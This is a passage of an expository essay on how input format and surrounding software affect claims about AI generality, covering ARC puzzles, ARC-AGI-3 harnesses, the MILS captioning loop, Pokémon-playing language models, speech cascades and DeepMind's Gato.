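With pictures, the scores understate the models' grasp of the rules instead. When it could use Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent. The corresponding figures were 23.5 and 5.8 for Gemini, and 14.4 and 6.9 for Claude. So for some puzzles, a model understood the picture well enough to find the rule but failed to apply it. This is a fairly well-defined kind of latent ability, though even o3 stated the intended rule for fewer than half of the tasks.

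Models may also be more familiar with the number format than with pictures. ARC's colour codes are arbitrary, so changing red from 2 to 7 throughout a puzzle should not affect the answer. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models had overfitted to the standard codes in ARC and its successor, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a case in which the foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think an ARC puzzle without naming ARC or explaining the codes. In its reasoning, the model still wrote the correct pairings, "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". It had probably learned them from ARC material in its training data. If so, its success on text depends partly on practice with this format, and it might score lower with an equally clear but unfamiliar code.

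### A network that treats the grids as images

Pictures may still be a good format for ARC despite the poor results with them. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) used a vision network, without a language model, to turn each puzzle's input image into an output image. The network solved some very hard puzzles and failed some that people find simple. In one puzzle, the examples left it unclear whether a red box should turn blue only when a blue line passes through it or whenever a line touches it. The network was allowed two guesses and followed a different rule in each. Answers therefore sometimes differ from the intended one because the puzzle is ambiguous, whether it is given as text or as pictures.

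In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of network, called VARC, alongside newer language models. They wrote a program that generates ConceptARC puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three examples and ten test grids. They gave the language models the puzzles as rows of numbers and trained VARC from scratch on puzzles from the generator.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B, text (%) | GPT-OSS-120B, text (%) | VARC, images (%) |
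|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and outside | 58.0 | 33.8 | 38.5 |
| Above and below | 73.4 | 57.0 | 37.1 |
| Horizontal and vertical | 73.2 | 47.8 | 9.3 |
| Count | 33.3 | 16.9 | 5.3 |
| Order | 40.3 | 16.1 | 0.1 |
| All 16 concepts | 63.5 | 45.4 | 17.6 |

VARC beat the larger of the two language models on "inside and outside", the concept in the puzzle of the box and the cup, but almost never solved a puzzle about order. This fits the idea that pictures make enclosure easy to detect but don't help much with ranking. However, VARC also did badly on "horizontal and vertical", which ought to suit a vision network just as well. The networks differ in size, design and training as well as format, so we can't tell from the table how much the format contributed. The table does show that a language model can learn a good deal about space from text, since Qwen3.5-27B solved 83 per cent of the test grids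 for "center", its best concept.

Solving a single grid is easier than learning the puzzle's rule. When Mondorf and colleagues required a model to get all ten test grids of a puzzle right, the best model succeeded on fewer than 24 per cent of puzzles. Some of the failures must be slips in copying numbers, but one would also expect success to drop if some of the model's rules fit the examples by accident.

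### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The older puzzles no longer separate strong systems from people. A preview of o3 reached 88 per cent on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same grids but harder rules, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026.

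ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, makes a move and sees what changes. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The score depends on how few moves a player needs:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

The human baseline comes from people who completed the level, and a cap prevents one very quick solution from dominating the average. A model that takes 100 moves where people take 10 scores 1 per cent. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

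The games also raised again the question of whether a score reflects the model's ability or the work of its engineers. A model needs a harness, the software that passes it each grid, stores its notes and carries out its moves. Engineers can put a great deal of knowledge into a harness. To demonstrate this, the foundation released one that scores 100 per cent on the 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. In line with Chollet's argument, its official rankings therefore used private games and, at launch, only a common prompt, on the ground that future general systems "will not need task-specific external handholding".

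A comparison in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report supports the rule. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with the Duke harness. In another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent either way. The foundation concluded that neither perception nor the input format was holding models back. The conclusion holds for TR87, because the same model succeeded through the same interface once people had supplied a strategy. The BP35 result leaves the question open, because a model that could not make sense of the grid would also have failed.

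Some of the low scores had a different cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI already used both in its ordinary products. They pass the check proposed above, because someone who had never seen ARC-AGI-3 would have chosen them.

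The foundation has since changed its rules. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, it may report two results for each model, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features the model's developer designed. The foundation still adds no outside tools by default, and systems with harnesses built for the games normally go on a separate community leaderboard.

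| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal. In the Standard result, the model had a notebook, and in the Provider Adapter result, it had the memory its developer built for general use. No engineer supplied a strategy for the private games in either case. But the developers knew by then what kind of game to expect, so the results meet Chollet's requirement more clearly for the individual games than for the format.

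Scores on the public games are harder to credit to the model, because anyone building a harness can study the games first. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues left the weights of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 unchanged. Their harness makes a model identify the objects in a grid, write the game's rules as a program, and test that program against what happens. The models did this work for each game, but people had chosen the approach. Strands Agents, a software project, gave Claude Opus 5 simpler tools for searching files and running programs, and reports that the model solved every level "without needing a single screenshot".

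A model can play ARC-AGI-3 without processing images. The foundation accepts models that cannot take images as input, and in OpenAI's tests the model received a text version of the grid after each move. A score of 100 per cent is therefore strong evidence that a model can explore, infer goals and plan on an unfamiliar grid, but it does not show whether the model could do so from a photograph of the screen. A few entrants have tried pictures. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a multimodal agent that scored 63.1 per cent on the public games and kept updating its weights from one game to the next.

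The strongest evidence against the critic is how GPT-6 Astra used the numbers. It rewrote the grids in its own shorthand, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position and state. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs to read the board and, in a maze game, to predict how the guards would move. People chose the original grid of numbers, but the model devised the format it used to solve the games. With the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside games.

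## Language models that perceive through other programs

An ARC grid exists as numbers before software draws it, so a short script can pass it to a language model without losing anything. Photographs and audio recordings have no such text behind them. Before a text-only model can work with them, another program has to convert them to text, and that program is usually a trained network too.

### Meta's captioning loop

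Ashutosh, Gandelsman and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can see and hear without any training*, had Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only language model, caption pictures, videos and sounds without changing any of its weights. They called the method MILS (Multimodal Iterative LLM Solver).

Other researchers had already combined ready-made models in this way. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) describes two examples. ZeroCap used CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to steer GPT-2 as it wrote. In Socratic Models, CLIP supplied a list of the objects, places and people in a picture, and a GPT model turned the list into a caption. In MILS, the language model generates guesses without such a list, and a second network scores them.

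As *Text-Only LLM Goes Multimodal* explains, the loop starts with Llama writing 30,000 to 50,000 captions of many kinds. A scorer then converts the picture and each caption into vectors of the same length and measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

score(c) = u · v(c) / (|u| × |v(c)|)

Here *u* is the picture's vector and *v(c)* is the vector of caption *c*. A program puts the 50 best captions into Llama's prompt with an instruction to write new ones. The scorer then rates the new captions, and the cycle repeats, typically for ten rounds.

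For example, the photograph might show a bicycle leaning against a blue door. The captions and scores below are invented to show how two rounds might go.

| Stage | Caption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | a blue door | 0.22 |
| Starting pool | a bicycle on a road | 0.21 |
| Starting pool | a boat on a lake | 0.05 |
| Round 1 | a bicycle in front of a blue door | 0.29 |
| Round 1 | a blue bicycle on a road | 0.19 |
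| Round 2 | a bicycle leaning against a blue door | 0.32 |
| Round 2 | a bicycle and a dog in front of a blue door | 0.26 |

The program drops the boat and returns the other two captions. Llama cannot see the picture, but both captions scored well, so it tries combining them. The scores from round 1 suggest that the door is blue and the bicycle is not. In round 2 Llama writes variations of the top-scoring caption. It has learned from text that people lean bicycles against things, so it guesses that this bicycle is leaning against something. The scorer gives that caption a high score and the caption with the dog a low one.

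#### Results and cost

The researchers used a different scorer for each kind of input. They evaluated the captions with METEOR, which compares each caption with human-written ones and gives credit for synonyms and shared word roots. The scores here are out of 100.

| Input | Scorer | MILS | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (MSCOCO) | SigLIP | 15.0 | 14.1, MeaCap |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | ViCLIP | 14.4 | 11.3, a model trained to caption videos |
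| Audio (Clotho) | ImageBind | 12.4 | 9.4, ZerAuCap |

MeaCap and ZerAuCap are also not trained for the specific task, so on images and audio MILS beat only other methods without such training. The video result is more impressive, although the competing method was trained on different video datasets from the one used in the test.

In *Zero-Shot, But at What Cost?*, Benhammou, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's code on 5,000 photographs and compared it with GPT-4V and BLIP-2, which both caption a picture in a single pass. BLIP-2 connects an image encoder to a language model through a small trained network. CIDEr, another measure of agreement with human captions, is shown here multiplied by 100.

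| System | METEOR | CIDEr | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILS | 15.0 | 32.3 | 116 h 40 min | $291.66 |
| GPT-4V | 27.3 | 59.2 | 6 h 48 min | $5.41 |
| BLIP-2 | 46.6 | 85.7 | 32 min | $0.65 |

MILS cost about 450 times as much as BLIP-2 and produced worse captions. Part of the difference in quality is stylistic, since both measures reward wording close to what people wrote. MILS described a surfer as "Individual in a wetsuit on the shore with a board", which is accurate but odd. It also made real mistakes, such as adding a turning bike to a night scene of a traffic light. The method makes such errors more likely, because a program that picks the highest-scoring captions out of tens of thousands tends to pick ones that the scorer has overrated.

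#### Where the perceptual training took place

The scorers had already learned about pictures and sounds before Llama began writing. *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (2025) describes how researchers train networks such as CLIP on pictures paired with text, adjusting the weights so that matching pairs get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get different ones. SigLIP, which scored the image captions for MILS, is a more efficient version of the same idea. The Decoder's *Meta's new MILS system teaches LLMs to handle multimedia data* fairly says that the method moves the training requirement into the scorer.

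The paper's title is therefore true only of Llama's weights, not of the whole system. Ashutosh and colleagues were more careful in a summary for general readers, where they wrote that the method needs no "additional" training.

Llama still did part of the work, because a scorer can rank captions but can't write them. According to AIWalker's *Meta's Open‑Source MILS Enables LLMs to See and Hear Without Training*, captions kept improving for the first 10 to 20 rounds. Enlarging the language model also helped more than enlarging the scorer. The language model's knowledge of what scenes usually contain evidently makes the search much more efficient. But if the scorer gave random scores, Llama would have no way to tell whether an image showed a bicycle or a boat.

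The loop has one advantage over an ordinary captioning program, which produces only one description. Llama could check whether the bicycle's front tyre is flat by proposing one caption with a flat tyre and one with an inflated tyre, then comparing their scores. This works only if the scorer's vectors encode the state of the tyre.

### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

MILS supplies a sense the language model lacks. The models in the 2025 Pokémon experiments already accepted images but read them so badly that developers gave them other programs as well.

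Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games in which the player explores towns and caves, fights battles and collects badges. Anthropic promoted Red as a test when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and its employee David Hershey ran a public livestream. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, then set up a similar stream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Blue. Julian Bradshaw compared the two that spring in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*

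| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Red) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot with a grid of coordinates | Screenshot with more detailed text labels |
| Game state as text | Facts read from the game's memory | A text map of the area, among other data |
| Finding a route | A tool that walks to a chosen square on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that plans routes across explored areas |
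| Actions by mid-run | About 215,000 | About 68,000 |

By then Gemini had gone nearly twice as far through the game. BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* quotes a Google product lead who announced that Gemini had earned its fifth badge when the next best model had three, and who added that the models used different harnesses. Gemini finished the game in May 2025, but Claude 3.7 never did.

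Bradshaw concluded that nobody could tell which model was better. Both were poor at reading the screen, so Gemini's labels and map were a large advantage. He thought Claude might have the better route-finding tool. A commenter disagreed, because Claude's tool reached only squares on the screen, while Gemini's could cross half a map and so bypass a maze. Zhang also changed his harness during the run, adding Gemini's route planner only when a maze in the Rocket Hideout required it. A single attempt took weeks, so each model had in effect one try, in a game where a full inventory at the wrong moment could delay progress by days. Zhang asked viewers of *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) not to treat the streams as a serious competition.

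To compare the models more fairly, a friend of Bradshaw's ran Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 on the same basic software. *Research Notes* later described the test. The differences between the models were small. Without a refined harness, all of them struggled to leave the bedroom where the game begins.

#### Runs with less help

Zhang gradually removed the helpers he had written. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that from the next game onward, Gemini received general tools for writing programs, keeping notes and defining assistants, and built its own route planners and battle advisers. Gemini completed two more Pokémon games this way in 2025.

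The researchers then automated the process. Periodically, the model reviewed its recent play and rewrote its own instructions, notes and helper programs. They compared this with a minimal harness on Pokémon Emerald, testing three sizes of Gemini 3 and measuring progress by 31 milestones. The largest model, Pro, reached every milestone at a median cost of $130 when it built its own helpers, and 98 per cent of them for $215 on the minimal harness. The smallest, Flash-Lite, reached 20 per cent of the milestones on the minimal harness and at most 13 per cent when it had to build helpers. Making a useful converter evidently takes skill that weaker models lack. Even the minimal harness included a text map of the visible area, which the researchers supplied because the models were weak at spatial reasoning.

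Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May 2026. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes the win to better vision. It says Opus 4.5 and 4.6 got stuck for long periods in Victory Road, a cave where the player must push boulders onto floor switches, because they could not see the switches. A commenter who had watched the same stream disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 did notice the odd-looking tile and wondered whether it was a switch, but usually dismissed it as decoration. As with ARC puzzles given as pictures, it is hard to tell whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly about it.

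The strongest result with little help is Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), a blog post, describes a harness that gave the model one screenshot and its own notes each turn, along with a single tool for pressing buttons. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40, which confirms that it can play from pictures. But it also wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game mentioned it, although it had been instructed not to rely on memory. It had read about Pokémon in training, so the screenshots were not its only source of information about the game.

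The blogger had previously examined nine public programs for playing Pokémon with language models. Several were described as showing the model only the screen but also gave it coordinates from the game's memory, and one never passed on the screenshot. Only one relied on screenshots alone. A score from such a program is weak evidence about a model's vision until someone has read the code.

### What a transcript leaves out

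Speech is a clearer example of what a converter can lose. Suppose a caller tells a helpline "No, I'm fine, really" in a shaking voice while someone shouts in the background. Speech recognition software will probably get all four words right, but the transcript will not record the tremor or the shouting. A language model that reads only the transcript may well end the call.

Information theory states the limit exactly. Let *X* be the recording, *T* the transcript that a program makes from it, and *A* the right answer to some question about the call. Then

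I(A; T) ≤ I(A; X)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The language model can add general knowledge, such as that people who say "really" are sometimes not fine, but no amount of reasoning will recover what the transcript dropped. If the question is only what the caller said, a perfect transcript loses nothing and the two sides are equal.

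A model that takes audio directly avoids this limit, provided it uses the extra information. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested this by comparing speech models with cascades, in which one program transcribes the speech and a language model answers from the text. The language models on both sides were matched, so that any difference would come from how the models received the speech. One speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade. Another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently, and the cascades did better with background noise. The speech models' internal activity contained information about the manner of speaking, but the models failed to use it. The paper attributes this to their training, which did little to reward attention to tone.

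So the tremor in the caller's voice may reach the network and still not affect the answer. Similarly, Image GPT could not use its knowledge of frogs to label images until researchers attached a classifier to it. A defender could fairly call this latent ability, since the information is already inside the model, which lacks only the training to act on it. That defence fails for a language model that reads a transcript, because the tremor never reaches the model.

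*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the opposite result for noise. It compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts audio, with a cascade of Whisper and a closely matched language model. Qwen did better at every noise level. Its advantage in F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, averaged 5.8 points across seven noisy conditions and reached 11.2 points when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech. Much of the gap probably arises because the cascade's language model can't go back to the sound when Whisper gets a word wrong. The two studies used different models, and the second tested only one that takes audio, so they don't establish which method handles noise better in general.

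Either comparison can mislead if a model can guess the answers without hearing the audio. *ESCUCHA* (2026), a test of spoken Spanish, therefore includes language models that receive no audio, alongside direct models, a cascade and people. Only the part of a model's score above the no-audio baseline can count as evidence that it used the recording.

### Whether model and converter make one general system

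A defender of generality can accept all this and still argue that the combined system is what matters. Llama captions photographs when paired with SigLIP and sounds when paired with ImageBind, so the combined system reformats its own inputs.

How far this argument applies depends on how much the converter does. A bat detector lowers ultrasonic calls until a person can hear them, but it is the listener who identifies the bat, having learned which clicks belong to which species. If a companion with the same device says "that's a pipistrelle", a listener who repeats it has identified nothing. Most converters fall between the detector and the companion. A script that prints pixel values is like the detector. SigLIP is closer to the companion, although it only scores how good each guess is.

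Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability does not capture this difference well, because it allows any suitable background conditions. Read literally, it implies that Llama can caption photographs, and that so can a model that merely copies out another program's caption. The definition needs a limit on how much the surroundings may contribute, just as a claim about fine-tuning needs a limit on the amount of training. One way to check the language model's contribution is to replace it with a much weaker one. If the system does almost as well, most of its ability comes from the converter.

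Credit also depends on who chose the converter. The listener realised that there were calls she could not hear and decided to buy a bat detector. Researchers chose SigLIP for pictures and ImageBind for sound, and Zhang decided that Gemini needed a route planner. Under Chollet's developer-aware standard, it matters that these people had met the problem before the system did. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a case where the credit is divided further. Jev, which is not a language model, only picked from lists of choices, and Claude Opus 5 guided it when it got stuck.

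In 2025 one of Bradshaw's readers suggested letting a model write its own supporting software for Pokémon. Bradshaw doubted that the models of the time could do it, because they did not seem to understand their own flaws. GPT-6 Astra has since done this for NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) describes spending months on a harness for the game, convinced that careful handcrafting was the way to win. The model then built its own harness, including programs for tedious tasks and files for its notes, and won on its third attempt. Kenny neither wrote nor read the code. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that the same model played World of Warcraft without seeing it, using the data that the server sends to players' computers. It cleared the first area in 40 minutes without dying.

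These cases show that a person doesn't always have to prepare the format, but only for worlds that are already digital. NetHack draws its dungeon in text characters, and a game server sends positions as numbers. For a photograph, the model would have to find a trained network such as SigLIP, which an agent that can search for and install software could plausibly do. If no such network existed, as with a new kind of sensor, the model would have to collect examples, work out what each one showed and train a converter itself. Doing that would be much better evidence of generality than choosing a network that people had already built.

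A language model that relies on another program to perceive sound would also have to recognize when it needs that program. A person who knows that bats are flying overhead in apparent silence has a reason to use a bat detector. But a model that reads "No, I'm fine, really" in a transcript has a complete, grammatical sentence, so it has no particular reason to request the recording, even though the speaker's tone might change the meaning.

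## Gato: one network for text, images and robot control

In 2022 DeepMind trained Gato, a single transformer for both seeing and acting, from random weights on text, pictures, video games and robot movements together. The same set of weights then handled 604 tasks. In 596 of them, the network played a game or moved a real or simulated body. The other eight used collections of text, or of pictures with text. The researchers kept the network to 1.18 billion weights so that it could respond fast enough to control a real robot arm.

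### Turning a robot's movements into tokens

*A Generalist Agent* gives a conversion rule for each kind of data. The software splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000. It cuts pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small convolutional network, trained along with the rest, turns each patch into a vector. Button presses are already whole numbers. Joint angles and motor commands are not, so the software divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and numbers the bins from 32,000 to 33,023, just after the text vocabulary. A logarithmic formula first squeezes larger values into that range:

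F(x) = sign(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

Suppose Gato controls a robot arm with an 80-by-64-pixel camera and seven joint-angle sensors, using motor commands of five numbers each. One sensor reads 3.0. Gato's formula turns this into 0.562, which falls in bin 799, so the token is 32,799. One motor setting is 0.3, which needs no rescaling and falls in bin 665, so its token is 32,665.

| Part of the step | Raw data | Tokens | Counted in the loss? |
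|---|---|---|---|
| Camera picture | 80 × 64 pixels | 20 | no |
| Joint angles | 7 numbers | 7 | no |
| Separator | none | 1 | no |
| Motor command | 5 numbers | 5 | yes |

When Gato controls the arm, the software supplies the first 28 tokens and the network generates the last five, one at a time. The software converts those five into motor settings, the arm moves, and the software adds the next picture and joint angles to the end of the sequence. People specify in advance how many action tokens each robot or game needs. They also start the sequence with a prompt, such as a recorded demonstration, to indicate the task.

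Gato could take in 1,024 tokens at once, enough for 31 of these steps. If the arm acts 20 times a second, that is about a second and a half of memory.

The loss is the same as a language model's, except that it skips some of the tokens:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Here *sₜ* is the token at position *t*, and *mₜ* is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. In the example, only five of the 33 tokens count toward the loss. Gato therefore learned to use pictures as input without learning to predict them. Image GPT, by contrast, could predict pixels but couldn't name what they showed.

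Most of the recorded actions came from expert programs, usually networks that researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for a single task or family of tasks. Gato learned to imitate these actions. Training Gato took about four days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, not counting the computing needed to train the experts.

### Results by domain

DeepMind's researchers scored each control task on a scale where 0 is the result of acting at random and 100 is the expert's result. Gato reached at least 50 on more than 450 tasks, about three-quarters of the total. It matched the expert on nearly 200, mostly in simulated 3D worlds.

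| Domain | Gato's result |
|---|---|
| Atari games | At least the average human score on 23 of 51 |
| BabyAI (following written instructions in a grid world) | Over 80% of the expert score on nearly all levels |
| Meta-World (a simulated robot arm) | Over half the expert score on 44 of 45 tasks |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies, using joint readings) | Over half the expert score on 21 of 30 tasks |
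| Stacking unfamiliar shapes with a real arm | 50.2% success, against 49% for a specialised network |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, since Gato made only 1,000 attempts. A tie is still a good result for a network that also chats and plays Atari games.

The Atari results are the clearest sign that sharing one network across tasks reduced performance. The researchers trained a network with the same architecture and number of weights on the 51 Atari games alone. It beat the average human on 44 of them, compared with Gato's 23, and in the other seven the experts it imitated were below the human average. The researchers thought this suggested that a larger Gato would do better. They had some evidence, since among versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, the larger ones did clearly better after the same amount of training. But Gato spent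 most of its training on things other than Atari, so the gap may be due to too little Atari training as much as to too few weights.

For captions and chat, the researchers published samples instead of scores, and called both abilities "rudimentary". Of Gato's first three captions for one picture, one mentioned pistachios with coffee on the side, another a bowl and a glass of liquid, and the third banana bread next to a cup of coffee. Its chat replies were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong, even in a hand-picked selection. *Deepmind*, an article about Gato in The Decoder, judged that other systems of the time wrote and described pictures better. But some of those systems were far larger (GPT-3 had about 150 times as many weights), so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from combining modalities and how much from Gato's smaller size.

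A language model of the same size would make a fairer comparison. One reader, commenting online before studying the detailed results, said they would be "quite surprised" if Gato beat such a model on language-only tasks, and a little surprised if it beat a same-sized specialist at robotics or games. The Atari experiment supported the second prediction. The paper doesn't test the first, but it was probably right, because plain text made up only about 7 per cent of Gato's training.

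### The tasks held back from training

These scores all come from tasks that Gato was trained on or, for the real arm, from new shapes in a familiar task. To test whether Gato could learn something new, the researchers withheld four tasks from the training data. They wanted to teach these tasks by putting a few demonstrations in the prompt, but informative demonstrations did not fit into 1,024 tokens, so they fine-tuned the network on a limited number of demonstrations instead.

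To save computation, the researchers used the version with 364 million weights. They compared a network trained on all the other data with one trained only on tasks from the same collection, one trained only on text and pictures, and one with random weights. The table shows how each kind of earlier training compared with random weights.

| Withheld task | All other data | Same collection only | Text and pictures only |
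|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Helped most | Helped | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Helped most, by a smaller margin | Helped | Hurt |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Helped | Helped about as much | Helped |
| Atari boxing | Hurt | Hurt | Hurt |

The last column bears most directly on new modalities, because that network had never controlled anything before. Its training on text and pictures helped only with collecting apples. The researchers suggest that the apple world, though simulated, looks natural enough for experience with photographs to carry over. The pole and assembly tasks involve no images, so that experience was less applicable to them.

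The Boxing result is harder to explain. The researchers hypothesize that the game looks very different from the rest of the data. That would explain why photographs didn't help, but the network in the middle column had trained on dozens of other Atari games and also did worse than one starting from random weights. Perhaps Atari games look as different from one another as they do from photographs. Or the earlier training may have made the weights harder to adapt, as in the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in small networks learning Python.

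*One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a commentary on the paper, found it unimpressive that one giant network could do the work of 600 small ones, but fascinating that earlier training had helped with three of the four new tasks. Much of that help came from closely related tasks, though. Data from outside the collection improved results on the pole task and, to a lesser extent, the assembly task; the researchers observed no added benefit on the apples task.

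Gato did best with new variations on a familiar skill. The researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the robot arm stacking shapes that were not in its original training data. With ten demonstrations, it matched the expert that had produced them, and with 100 or 1,000 it did better than the expert. Its performance dropped slightly with 5,000. Larger versions of Gato generally needed fewer demonstrations than smaller ones.

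In a further test, the researchers also changed the goal. Every stacking demonstration in Gato's training had shown a red block going on top of a blue one. The researchers steered the real arm with a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations of a blue block going on top of a green one, which took two hours and 45 minutes. After they fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations of the same task, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time. A network trained from scratch on blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. It consistently moved towards the blue block and sometimes got it on top of the green one, but almost never completed a stable stack.

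The simulated demonstrations may explain some of that gap, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it. Gato could already grip a block and set it down, and mainly had to learn which block went where, yet it needed hundreds of examples to learn a change that a person would understand from one sentence. The ten demonstrations of new shapes more plausibly count as the very small amount of fine-tuning that Harding and Sharadin accept as indirect evidence about the original model.

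None of these experiments gave the full Gato a new modality. For example, it had never received sound, and the researchers did not test how much work adding sound would take.

### The argument over scale

De Freitas, one of Gato's creators, used "scale" to mean smarter memory and faster sampling as well as a bigger network. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* quotes him as writing that solving these challenges "is what will deliver AGI", or artificial general intelligence. The held-out tests give him some support on memory. Demonstrations did not fit in Gato's prompt, so the researchers had to change its weights to teach it a new task. A longer context would remove that obstacle, but nobody could test at the time whether Gato would then have learned from the demonstrations.

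The critics replied that doing many trained tasks is different from being able to learn new ones. Mike Cook, of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, was quoted in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI makes me fear humans will never achieve* (2022), the column that provoked de Freitas. Cook said that an outsider might think Gato could easily learn another ten or fifty tasks, "and it can't do that". He compared Gato's switching between writing and robot control to GPT-3's ability to tell English from Python code. The blue-on-green test shows that Gato could learn at least one more task, but only after people had spent hours demonstrating it.

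Jacob Andreas of MIT distinguished between a "generalist" system and a "general" one in MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool*. He said Gato was a generalist because it could do many things, but a general system would adapt to tasks unlike those in its training, and researchers were still far from building one. He added that larger models would still lack lifelong learning, the ability to be taught something once and apply it everywhere it matters. The article described Gato as a small but significant advance because DeepMind's earlier game-playing program AlphaZero had to learn chess and Go separately.

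Loukides (2022), in *Closer to AGI?*, asked whether a system would need thousands or millions of tasks to count as general, and whether anyone could list them. This is a serious problem for a method that depends on expert recordings of each task. It would matter less if training on some tasks made others much easier to learn, so the held-out tests are better evidence about generality than the count of 604 tasks.

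In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough. But he objected that errors no healthy person would make had persisted despite years of growth in data and computing, which suggested to him that the field needed new ideas. Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind, allowed that scaling might be enough but saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling would produce human-level generalisation. Two of de Freitas's co-authors declined to predict whether Gato was heading towards AGI.

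Gato was small compared with GPT-3, and both sides tended to think this left it plenty of room for improvement. But *Gato's Generalisation* argues that it was a decent size for the games and control tasks it performed. An early DeepMind program had learned Atari games from only the four most recent frames, while Gato could look back over perhaps 50. Size alone therefore doesn't explain Gato's weaker scores.

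The reader who had predicted the language result later explained that Gato was uninteresting as a sign of progress because it did worse on most of its tasks and did not make up for this by doing something earlier systems could not. The reader did not object to combining tasks in one network, and agreed that larger networks would probably gain more from it. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey by researchers who work on robots and simulated agents, similarly noted that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework. The blue-on-green test is the best evidence against this low estimate of Gato, although the new task in that test was closely related to an old one.

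### Later generalist robot models

Training a network like Gato from random weights takes a lot of computing power. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) reports that researchers have therefore begun to build on models that already handle text and images. The paper still ranked Gato first for the diversity of its decision-making tasks.

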